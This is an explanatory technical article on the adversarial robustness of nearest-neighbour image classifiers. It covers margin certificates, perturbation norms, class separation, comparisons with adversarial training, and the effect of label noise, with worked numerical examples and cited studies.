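# Nearest-neighbour classifiers under adversarial perturbation: their robustness, their low accuracy and their uses in defence

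## What are nearest-neighbour classifiers and adversarial perturbations?

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the stored examples it most resembles. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed the idea in 1951. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns neural networks, which can label photographs with very few errors but still mislabel a photograph that someone has altered too slightly for the eye to notice.

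Nearest-neighbour classification, an old method, resists attacks that defeat far more accurate networks, but hardly anyone uses it as a defence. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) measures this resistance but does not recommend the method for classifying images from their raw pixels.

### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) labels a new input by comparing it with stored training examples whose labels are known. Each input is a list of numbers. For an image, these are usually the brightness values of its pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The rule computes the distance from the new input to every stored example, takes the k closest, and assigns the most common label among them. With k = 1 (1-NN), it copies the label of the single closest example. The distance is usually Euclidean, which is ordinary straight-line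 distance extended to as many dimensions as the input has numbers. Apart from storing the examples, k-NN does all its computing when a new input arrives.

Suppose each input consists of just two measurements, so that it is a point on graph paper. Three red training examples lie at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and three blue ones at (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 4). A new point arrives at (1.8, 1.8). Its closest neighbour is the blue example at (2, 2), about 0.28 away, so 1-NN answers "blue". The next two neighbours are the red examples at (1, 2) and (2, 1), each about 0.82 away, so 3-NN counts two red votes against one blue and answers "red". Which answer is better depends on whether the blue example at (2, 2) is a fluke or a sign that blue really does extend that far. A larger k smooths over isolated examples, and it also blurs real detail near the border between the classes. (With two classes, an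 odd k avoids ties.)

Under 1-NN, every training example has a region of points that are closer to it than to any other example, called its Voronoi cell. Together the cells fill the space. In the graph-paper example, the wall between the cells of (2, 2) and (1, 2) runs along the vertical line halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 1.5. A horizontal wall at height 1.5 separates (2, 2) from (2, 1), and a diagonal wall separates it from (4, 4). So the cell of the blue example at (2, 2) is a triangle with corners at (1.5, 1.5), (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5).

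The same construction works in any number of dimensions, with flat bisecting planes in place of lines. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, use it to describe the decision boundary of 1-NN, the set of points where the predicted label changes. This boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. The diagonal wall between (2, 2) and (4, 4) is not part of it, because both examples are blue. To change a 1-NN prediction, an attacker must therefore move the input across the boundary into a cell with a different label.

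The natural yardstick for the accuracy of 1-NN is the Bayes error, B, the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve on a given kind of data. It is above zero whenever classes overlap. For example, if one in ten inputs with exactly the same measurements belongs to the minority class, even the best possible rule gets that one wrong. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with two classes, the error rate of 1-NN settles at no more than 2B(1 − B), and so at no more than twice the Bayes error, as the number of training examples grows without limit.

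As the training examples become denser, the one closest to a new input lies at practically the same point as the input. Their labels then behave like two independent draws from the same distribution, and 1-NN errs when they disagree. If the probability of class one at that point is η, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η). If η = 0.9, the best possible rule always guesses class one there and errs 10% of the time. 1-NN errs 18% of the time, because in 9% of cases only the input belongs to class one and in another 9% only its neighbour does. Averaging over all points gives the Cover–Hart bound, and 1-NN does as badly as the bound allows only when the labels are equally noisy everywhere.

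Cover and Hart assumed some smoothness in the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs, one essentially due to Charles Stone, that their bound holds for every distribution of points and labels. If k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly, the error of k-NN falls to the Bayes error. These results assume unlimited data, so they guarantee nothing for tens of thousands of images in a space of thousands of dimensions, where even the closest example may be far away.

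### Adversarial perturbations and their size

The term "adversarial examples" for deep networks comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and ran a numerical search for a very small change that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They succeeded on every sample they tried for every network they studied. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture whose altered copy can look identical to the original and still be labelled as another animal.

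These failures differ from ordinary sensitivity to noise. One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations chosen to fool it, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

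Three collections of labelled images recur in this research:

- MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale grid of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each in colour and 32 by 32 pixels in size.
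- ImageNet, in its standard version, contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and is much the hardest of the three.

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of size, and mathematicians call such a measure a norm. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual values of the image. Two norms matter most here:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, |δ₃|, …

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …)

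The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, however many other values also change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, the same distance that k-NN normally uses to find neighbours. A perturbation budget consists of a norm and a radius, which together set the largest change the attacker may make. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

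Attack budgets are often given in ℓ∞ and nearest-neighbour distances in ℓ2, so it helps to convert between them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a perturbation has the greatest ℓ2 length when it changes every value by the full 8/255. That length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 can make every change the ℓ∞ attacker can, and many others, such as turning one black pixel completely white. (That moves three values by 1 each, for a length of √3, or about 1.73.) The budget is also more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, which is 0.5. RobustBench is the public leaderboard of robust models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses.

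A perturbation budget only makes sense if no change within it alters the correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier could recover the label. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to alter the correct label. Hagai and Weiss looked at images altered within the larger ℓ2 budget of 1.74 and judged them almost indistinguishable from the originals.

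### Accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It doesn't measure whether the label changes at nearby points. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines the robustness radius of a classifier at an input as the distance from the input to the closest point that the classifier labels differently. In the graph-paper example, 1-NN labels the point (1.8, 1.8) blue, and the nearest points it labels red begin 0.3 to the left or 0.3 below, so the robustness radius is 0.3. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 can change the label, but one with a budget of 0.2 can't. The radius doesn't measure correctness. If the point really belongs to the red class, 1-NN is wrong about it and stays wrong under any change smaller than 0.3.

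Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation. Some papers, such as the one by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, call it astuteness. If a classifier labels eight of ten test images correctly, and an attacker with the agreed budget can make it mislabel three of those eight, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

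Robust error (here 50%) equals ordinary error (20%) plus the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attack can flip (30%). That share depends on how much of the data lies close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) use a general form of this split in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. Because robust error includes ordinary error, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. This limit matters a great deal for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which mislabel many ordinary images even without an attack.

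For neural networks, the second part is usually the larger. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on MNIST reached a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but it labelled only 6.4% of the images correctly under a simple one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its true robust accuracy could be lower, since a stronger attack might succeed where the simple one failed. Any figure obtained by running attacks is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. A lower limit requires certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters a given prediction.

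A robustness figure means little unless the clean accuracy is reported with it. An extreme example is a classifier that answers "cat" for every image. No perturbation can change its answer, so its robustness radius is infinite everywhere. The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so this classifier has a clean accuracy of 10%, and its robust accuracy is also 10% under every budget. It would not be a good defence, yet it beats most ordinary networks on robust accuracy, because theirs is close to zero at the usual budgets.

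Wang and colleagues observe that only a constant classifier can have a robustness radius above some fixed minimum at every possible input. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary, and points right beside it have a radius close to zero. Researchers therefore measure robustness around real data, where a reasonable goal is to keep the boundary away from the places where inputs actually occur.

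### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence for neural networks, and the one that nearest-neighbour classifiers have to be compared with. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training images. For each image, adversarial training first searches within the budget for a perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues express this as the single problem of finding the parameters that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. For the search they used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The search makes training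 much slower. Hagai and Weiss found that TRADES, a well-known variant, took about 75 times as long as standard training on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training can also produce a constant classifier, which assigns every image to the same class. This happened when Mądry and colleagues applied it to very small networks, although ordinary training could have made the same networks accurate. Larger networks do much better. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues was about 46% accurate under their strongest attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's analysis reaches 75.28% at the same budget. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best network without adversarial training.

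## Why does a small perturbation often leave the nearest neighbour's label unchanged?

1-NN resists some perturbations without being trained to, because moving an input changes its distance to any stored example by at most the length of the move. If the nearest example of the correct class is closer than every example of the other classes by more than twice that length, the label stays the same.

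### The margin certificate

Let d0 be the distance from an input x to the nearest training example of its correct class, and d1 the distance to the nearest example of any other class. The neighbour margin, m = d1 − d0, is positive when 1-NN labels x correctly and negative when it labels x incorrectly.

Now let an attacker add a perturbation δ of ℓ2 length r. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. The original input, the perturbed input and a stored example form a triangle, and one of its sides has length r. So the distance to that stored example can grow by at most r and shrink by at most r. After the attack, the nearest correct example is at most d0 + r away, and every wrong example is at least d1 − r away. The correct class still wins if

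d0 + r < d1 − r, which means r < (d1 − d0)/2 = m/2.

An ℓ2 perturbation shorter than half the margin therefore cannot change the label. Hagai and Weiss prove this for the test images on which 1-NN is "confident", meaning that the margin is large.

Suppose the nearest example with the correct label is 9 units from the input and the nearest with a wrong label is 10 units away. The margin is 1, and the certificate covers every perturbation shorter than half of that, 0.5. After a perturbation of length 0.4, the correct example is at most 9.4 away and every wrong one is at least 9.6 away, so the label stays the same whichever direction the attacker chose. The certificate takes almost no extra computation, since 1-NN has to measure these distances anyway.

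### The distance to the boundary

Half the margin is a cautious figure because it assumes that the perturbation moves the input directly away from the correct example and directly towards the wrong one. A perturbation can do both only when the input lies on the line between the two examples. Usually it does not, so changing the label takes a larger perturbation.

Call the correct example x0 and the wrong one x1. The input changes sides when it crosses the flat wall halfway between them, where its distances to both are equal. Expanding the squared distances from the perturbed input gives

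‖x + δ − x1‖² − ‖x + δ − x0‖² = d1² − d0² − 2δ·(x1 − x0).

The dot product δ·(x1 − x0) multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. While the whole expression is positive, x0 is the closer example. An attacker who can afford a length r does the most damage by pointing δ in the direction from x0 to x1, which makes the dot product r‖x1 − x0‖. The input then reaches the wall when

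r = (d1² − d0²) / (2‖x1 − x0‖).

Wang and colleagues (2019) use this formula to certify 1-NN predictions. If the two stored examples above are 12 units apart, the distance to the wall is (100 − 81)/24, or about 0.79, compared with 0.5 from the margin alone.

The formula also equals m/2 multiplied by (d0 + d1)/‖x1 − x0‖. The second factor is never below 1, again by the triangle inequality, so the wall is never closer than half the margin. The exact distance depends on where the two examples lie. It would be 0.5 if they were 19 units apart, on opposite sides of the input, and 9.5 if they were only 1 unit apart, on the same side with one directly behind the other. The graph-paper point (1.8, 1.8) from the previous section shows the same effect on a small scale. If its true class is blue, half its margin is about 0.27, while the formula gives exactly the robustness radius of 0.3.

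With thousands of training examples, the nearest wrong example need not have the nearest wall. Add another wrong example at a distance of 10.2 from the input and 19 from x0. It is farther away than x1, but its wall is only about 0.61 from the input, compared with 0.79 for x1. A valid certificate has to take the smallest value over all wrong examples. Even that smallest value is never worse than half the margin, as Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove. (They study classifiers that replace the stored examples with a smaller set of learned ones, and 1-NN is the special case that keeps them all.)

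Taking the other correct examples into account can raise the certified bound. To make a wrong example the nearest neighbour, the attacker has to move the input closer to it than to every correct example. For each correct example, the input must cross the plane halfway between that example and the wrong one, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the distance to the farthest of these planes. Wang and colleagues compute this distance for each wrong example and use the smallest as their bound. For 100 correctly classified MNIST test images, the bound averaged 1.370 in ℓ2, about nine tenths of the 1.491 average for the exact smallest perturbation that changed the label.

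### More than one neighbour

The argument extends to k-NN with an odd k. A majority then requires s = (k + 1)/2 votes, so we compare the distances to the s-th nearest correct example and the s-th nearest wrong one, instead of the nearest of each. If the wrong one is farther away by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/2 changes the label. After such a perturbation, the s nearest correct examples are still closer than all but at most s − 1 of the wrong examples, so at least s of the k neighbours vote for the correct class. This holds for any number of classes, because s votes out of k are a majority however the other votes are split.

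In the graph-paper example, 3-NN labels the point (1.8, 1.8) red. The second-nearest red example is 0.82 away and the second-nearest blue one is 3.11 away, so the label stays red under any perturbation shorter than about 1.14. 1-NN labels the same point blue, and a perturbation of just over 0.3 can change that label. An attacker can exploit a single isolated example to change a 1-NN prediction, but that example has only one of the three votes in 3-NN.

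*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a sharper bound, which also uses the distances to the walls. For each wrong example, it takes the s-th largest wall distance over the correct examples. The bound is the s-th smallest of these values. The time needed to compute the bound doesn't depend on k, but the bound becomes looser as k grows. In the 2019 experiments on telling the digits 0 and 8 apart, the average certified length fell slightly, from 2.268 with k = 1 to 2.183 with k = 9, while the shortest successful perturbations that the authors' attack found grew from 2.494 to 3.786.

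The true robust error lies between the error an attack finds and the upper bound from certification, and the gap can be wide. On MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, an attack made 11-NN wrong on only 10.4% of test images, while the 2020 paper could not certify it on 36.0%. The exact robust error of 1-NN at that budget is 27.4%, which falls between those two figures, so they don't settle whether 11-NN is more or less robust than 1-NN.

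### What an ℓ∞ budget costs

In an image with N values, a perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to √N × ε, so one safe way to certify an ℓ∞ budget is to require an ℓ2 certificate √N times as large. For CIFAR-10 and the usual budget of 8/255, the required certificate is 1.74, the length given in the previous section, so the neighbour margin has to exceed about 3.48. If the input in the worked example were a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ2 certificate of 0.79 would convert to an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.79/√3,072, or about 0.014. That is 3.6/255, less than half the budget.

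(Budgets in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, cost nothing extra. A perturbation is never longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1, so the ℓ2 certificate applies as it stands.)

Dividing by √N assumes the worst case, in which x0 and x1 differ by the same amount in every value. One can do better by returning to the dot product. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker's best choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction that leads from x0 towards x1. This makes the dot product ε‖x1 − x0‖₁, where the subscript marks the ℓ1 norm, and the distance to the wall becomes

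ε = (d1² − d0²) / (2‖x1 − x0‖₁).

Suppose the 12 units between x0 and x1 come from equal differences in a quarter of the 3,072 values. Their ℓ1 distance is then about 333, and the formula certifies 0.029, or 7.3/255, twice as much as the cruder conversion. The more the difference between two examples is concentrated in a few values, the less an ℓ∞ attacker gains from being able to change all of them.

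Another option is to choose the neighbours by ℓ∞ distance. The half-margin proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any distance that satisfies that inequality, as Voráček and Hein point out. An ℓ∞ margin of m then certifies an ℓ∞ budget of m/2, with no factor of √N.

1-NN is less accurate with the ℓ∞ distance than with ℓ2. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured its clean accuracy with both. On CIFAR-10 it was 35.46% with ℓ2 and 18.23% with ℓ∞, and on MNIST it was 96.92% with ℓ2 and 78.92% with ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the value where two images differ most, which makes it a poor guide to what the images show. Choosing between the two distances therefore means accepting either a smaller certificate or lower accuracy.

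### Why a network's answer can change so quickly

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The margin certificate relies entirely on the fact that the distance to the nearest example of a class has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means that moving the input by r changes this distance by at most r.

A neural network computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a matching certificate for networks. If the scores have a known Lipschitz constant L, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

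(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

can change the answer. Networks made of standard layers do have such a constant (attention layers are an exception), but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. The cheap way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, and this product grows very fast. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3 could together stretch them by up to 59,049. A lead of 10 in the scores would then certify only perturbations shorter than about 0.00012. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, they computed bounds of this kind, found them large, and offered this as a preliminary explanation.

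A large bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the true constant may be far smaller. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the steepness of trained networks near real images. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the perturbation that changed the outputs most per unit of ℓ∞ size, then averaged the results. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had an average steepness of 425.71. It labelled 93.81% of clean images correctly, but none under attack at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). A network trained with the strongest TRADES setting they tried had an average steepness of 13.05, and its accuracy was 84.46% on clean images and 48.58% under attack.

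Steepness is only part of the explanation, because it also matters how far the winning score is ahead of the others. Two of the other CIFAR-10 networks were almost equally steep, at 28.53 and 28.01, yet one was 21.32% accurate under attack and the other 43.66%. Still, ordinary training rewards a network for right answers at the training images without limiting how fast the scores change between them, whereas 1-NN has that limit built in.

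### How far apart the classes are

A limit on how fast distances change is useful only if the classes are some distance apart. Yang and colleagues call labelled data r-separated if any two examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart. An attacker who can move each example by less than r can then never move two examples of different classes to the same point, so no perturbed input has two conflicting correct labels.

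They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. Their four datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of digits from house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups a subset of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. The table shows the smallest distances they found, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest gap, test to training | Smallest gap, training to training | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
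|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

In every row, the smallest gap is more than twice the budget. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with a gap of 0.094 when twice the budget is 0.062. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement over the training and test images together and also found a gap of about 0.212. Half of that is about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255.

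The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad examples. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, so no classifier could label both copies correctly, even without an attacker. The closest remaining pair includes an image whose label is plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to reach the gap of 0.094. From Restricted ImageNet they removed two very noisy images and three pairs of identical images, each pair labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

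For a typical CIFAR-10 training image, most of the gap to the nearest image with a different label exists because any two photographs tend to differ a good deal in at least one pixel, whatever they show. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476, though the smallest such distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125. Such a gap protects against small perturbations, but it doesn't make the nearest neighbour a good guide to the class.

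Separation between classes directly guarantees the robustness of 1-NN on its training images. A training image is its own nearest neighbour, so d0 = 0 and the certificate is half the distance to the nearest image of another class. Hagai and Weiss tested this on the 45 two-class problems formed from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The robust accuracy of 1-NN on the training images was 100% in every problem, both at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at 1.74 in ℓ2. Networks trained with TRADES, tuned separately for each problem, averaged about 75% and 29% respectively on the same images, although TRADES explicitly trains them to resist the ℓ∞ attack on those images.

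The guarantee has less margin in ℓ2 than the ℓ∞ gaps suggest. Park and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 2.83 apart in ℓ2. Half of that is about 1.41, which is below 1.74, so the guarantee alone doesn't cover the closest images. It does cover most of them, because the smallest ℓ2 gap between two classes averaged 5.06 over pairs of classes.

### Measuring the distance to a whole class

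Separation alone guarantees much less about a new image than about a training image, because a new image is not its own nearest neighbour. Separation keeps examples of other classes away from the image, but it doesn't ensure that an example of the correct class is close. Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in theory with a classifier that computes the distance from an input to the support of each class, which is the set of all inputs that could belong to that class, including those that nobody has collected. The classifier divides each distance by r and picks the class with the smallest result.

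If the supports are r-separated, this classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against perturbations shorter than r. An unperturbed input lies inside the support of its own class, so its score is 0 for that class and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. If the supports of the CIFAR-10 classes were as far apart as the images in the dataset, a perturbation of 0.031 would leave an image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

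The distance-to-class classifier resembles 1-NN, but 1-NN can measure distances only to its stored examples. Suppose that each input is a single number, that red inputs can fall anywhere from 0 to 4, and that blue inputs can fall anywhere from 6 to 10. The gap is 2, so r = 1. Let the training set contain one red example at 0.5 and one blue example at 6.5. A red input at 3.8 is at distance 0 from the red support and 2.2 from the blue support, so the distance-to-class classifier labels it red until an attacker moves it by 1.2. But the input is 3.3 from the stored red example and only 2.7 from the blue one, so 1-NN labels it blue even without an attack. With a red example stored at 3.7, 1-NN would have been right. The two classifiers agree in general only when the training examples fill the supports, which takes unlimited data.

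In practice nobody knows the supports, and the gaps are measured on finite collections, so unseen images of different classes could lie closer together than the measured gaps. However, no test image in the table is closer to a training image of another class than the two closest training images of different classes are to each other.

Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not have to be traded off on these datasets. To check that a network could in principle have both, they trained some networks with the test images and their labels included. On CIFAR-10, such a network was 100.00% accurate on clean test images and 99.99% accurate under attack at a budget of 0.031. This shows that an accurate and robust network exists, but not how to find one from the training images alone.

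## When does this robustness hold, and when does it fail?

With enough training examples, 1-NN is robust if the classes are separated and every label is certain. If the classes overlap, so that the same input can carry either label, more examples make 1-NN less robust. The known remedies are to increase k with the number of training examples or to remove the conflicting examples before classifying.

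### Separated classes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a low-dimensional surface in the high-dimensional space of inputs, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. The number of dimensions left over is the surface's codimension. An attacker can push an input off the surface in any of those extra directions, where ordinary training gives a network no examples. When they trained ordinary networks to distinguish two concentric circles in a plane, 88% of the perturbations from a one-step attack lay within 10° of perpendicular to the circles, compared with about 11% expected for random directions.

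1-NN is robust to such pushes because of the shape of its Voronoi cells. Suppose that red examples lie 0.1 apart along a straight line, and blue examples lie directly opposite them on a parallel line 2 units away. Each red cell is only 0.1 wide along the line, where it is bounded by its red neighbours, but it extends a full unit towards the blue line. Pushing an input along the red line therefore only moves it into another red cell, and pushing it towards the blue line changes its label only after 1 unit, half the gap.

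How dense do the examples have to be? Let R be half the smallest gap between the classes, and let t be the sampling distance, meaning that every possible member of a class has a training example of that class within t. Theorem 3 guarantees that 1-NN is correct under every perturbation up to length r if

t ≤ 2(R − r).

A perturbed input is at most r from its own class, so it is at most r + t from a training example of that class. It is at least 2R − r from every other class. The nearest training example therefore has the correct class if r + t < 2R − r, which rearranges to the condition above.

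In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, red inputs fall between 0 and 4 and blue ones between 6 and 10, so R = 1. For a budget of 0.5, the condition allows t = 1. Red examples at 1 and 3 and blue ones at 7 and 9 are then enough.

The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface, D, but does not depend on the number of values in each input. For example, two classes might lie on flat parallel plates, 20 units wide in each of their D directions and 2 units apart. With a budget of 0.5, a regular grid that makes 1-NN robust needs about 100 examples per plate if D = 2, and about 3 × 10¹³ if D = 10. A dataset of ordinary size can therefore have separated classes and still be far too small to make 1-NN robust.

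*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) proves that if two classes are r-separated, the robust accuracy of k-NN tends to 100% for every budget below r as the amount of data grows, even with k = 1. It also shows that other methods, such as a histogram classifier, can become perfectly accurate on separated classes without becoming robust. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes and takes a majority vote within each. If one class occupies the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other the interval from 0.5 to 1, the box between them stays empty and gets a default label, which is wrong for inputs pushed into it from one side. At a budget of 0.1, this classifier's robust accuracy stays at 80% however much data it has. 1-NN avoids this problem because it labels every point in the gap by its nearest example.

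Robustness also depends on the choice of distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes that lie on concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions, the best boundary against ℓ2 attacks is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 unit from both classes. By their formula, the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.26 of the inner sphere. So in general, no classifier can be as robust as possible in both norms. As the examples become denser, the boundary of 1-NN approaches the best one for whichever distance it uses to find neighbours.

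### The comparison with adversarial training

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that 1-NN can need exponentially fewer examples than adversarial training. Their proof replaces adversarial training with an idealised learner that correctly labels every point within R of a training example. Its labels outside these balls can be arbitrary, and it counts as robust in the theorem only if the balls cover every point an attacker could reach. By a similar argument to the earlier one, this requires t ≤ R − r, which is half the limit for 1-NN.

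Halving the distance between examples matters little on a line but a great deal in many dimensions. For the flat plates, where R = 1, the exact requirements are t ≤ 2√(1 − r) for 1-NN and t ≤ √(1 − r²) for the idealised learner. The number of examples grows as 1/t to the power D, so the learner needs

(2/√(1 + r))ᴰ

times as many examples as 1-NN, which is at least 2 to the power D/2 (Theorem 4). With a budget of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.7 for D = 2 and about 135 for D = 10.

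A related theorem concerns a grid of balls that just covers a flat two-dimensional plate in a space of d dimensions. The balls occupy at most a fraction π/d of the region within one ball radius of the plate, or about 3% in 100 dimensions. A guarantee that holds only inside the balls therefore leaves almost all of that region unprotected.

A real network may not behave like the idealised learner. Its scores vary continuously, so training it on the balls also affects its answers between them, which may well be right. But it can fail even inside the balls, as the TRADES networks of Hagai and Weiss did on some of their training images. Theorem 4 therefore doesn't establish how many examples a real network needs.

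Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained real networks on 450 points from two-dimensional plates, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the attack size needed shrank as they added dimensions. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than 1-NN with 450 points, which made no errors on the attacked inputs.

The test favours 1-NN. Both plates carry the same grid of training points, so each point lies directly opposite one of the other class, and the 1-NN boundary is exactly the plane halfway between the plates. Adversarial training also uses the largest possible perturbation radius. The plates are 2 units apart, so balls of radius 1 around opposite points touch, leaving the network no room for its boundary. The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail on a problem that 1-NN solves perfectly, but it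 does not show how often such problems occur in real data.

### Overlapping classes

So far we have assumed that every possible input has one correct label. Now suppose that labels are noisy, and that for every input the more likely label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. As the training set grows, the accuracy of 1-NN tends to 82%, by the calculation in the first section, while the best possible rule reaches 90%. The robust accuracy of 1-NN tends to zero, however small the perturbation budget.

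This happens because about one training example in ten has the unlikely label, and these mislabelled examples are everywhere. Each has its own Voronoi cell, in which the classifier predicts the wrong label. As examples accumulate, the cells shrink and the nearest wrong one gets closer to any given input. If 100 examples lie within 0.01 of an input, the chance that none has the unlikely label is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so an attacker almost never needs a perturbation much larger than 0.01.

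Wang and colleagues proved in 2018 that this happens for every fixed k. They assume that the inputs have a density, that the probability of each label varies continuously near the input, and that this probability is neither 0 nor 1. The robustness radius at the input then tends to zero as the data grow. The proof has three steps:

1. Draw a small ball around the input, and inside it many smaller balls that do not overlap. With enough data, each of them contains at least k training examples.
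2. In each smaller ball, the k examples nearest the centre have some fixed chance of all carrying label 1, and some fixed chance of all carrying label 0. The results in different balls are independent.
3. With enough smaller balls, both outcomes almost certainly occur somewhere. Two points close to the input then get different predictions, so at least one of them differs from the prediction at the input itself.

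A larger fixed k only delays this. With 10% noise, the majority of a group of k examples is wrong 10% of the time for k = 1, 2.8% of the time for k = 3 and about 0.09% of the time for k = 9. These rates stay the same as the data grow, but the number of separate groups near the input increases without limit.

The delay can be very long in high dimensions. Distances between neighbouring examples shrink in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of examples and D is the dimension of the surface they lie on. Halving these distances takes 2ᴰ times as many examples, or about a million times as many if D = 20. So the theorem is consistent with the robustness that researchers measure on image collections, where mislabelled examples are rare and even the nearest mislabelled examples are far away. It also implies that collecting more data won't make 1-NN robust if the labels are noisy.

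### How large must k be?

If k grows with the data, the vote can become reliable at every point around an input. Wang and colleagues show that it is enough for k to be of order

√(d n log n),

where d is the number of values in each input. With a k this large, the share of each label among the k nearest examples is close to its expected value at all points of the space at once. k-NN then agrees with the Bayes classifier, the rule that always gives the likelier label, wherever one label is clearly likelier. In the limit it is robust wherever the Bayes classifier is.

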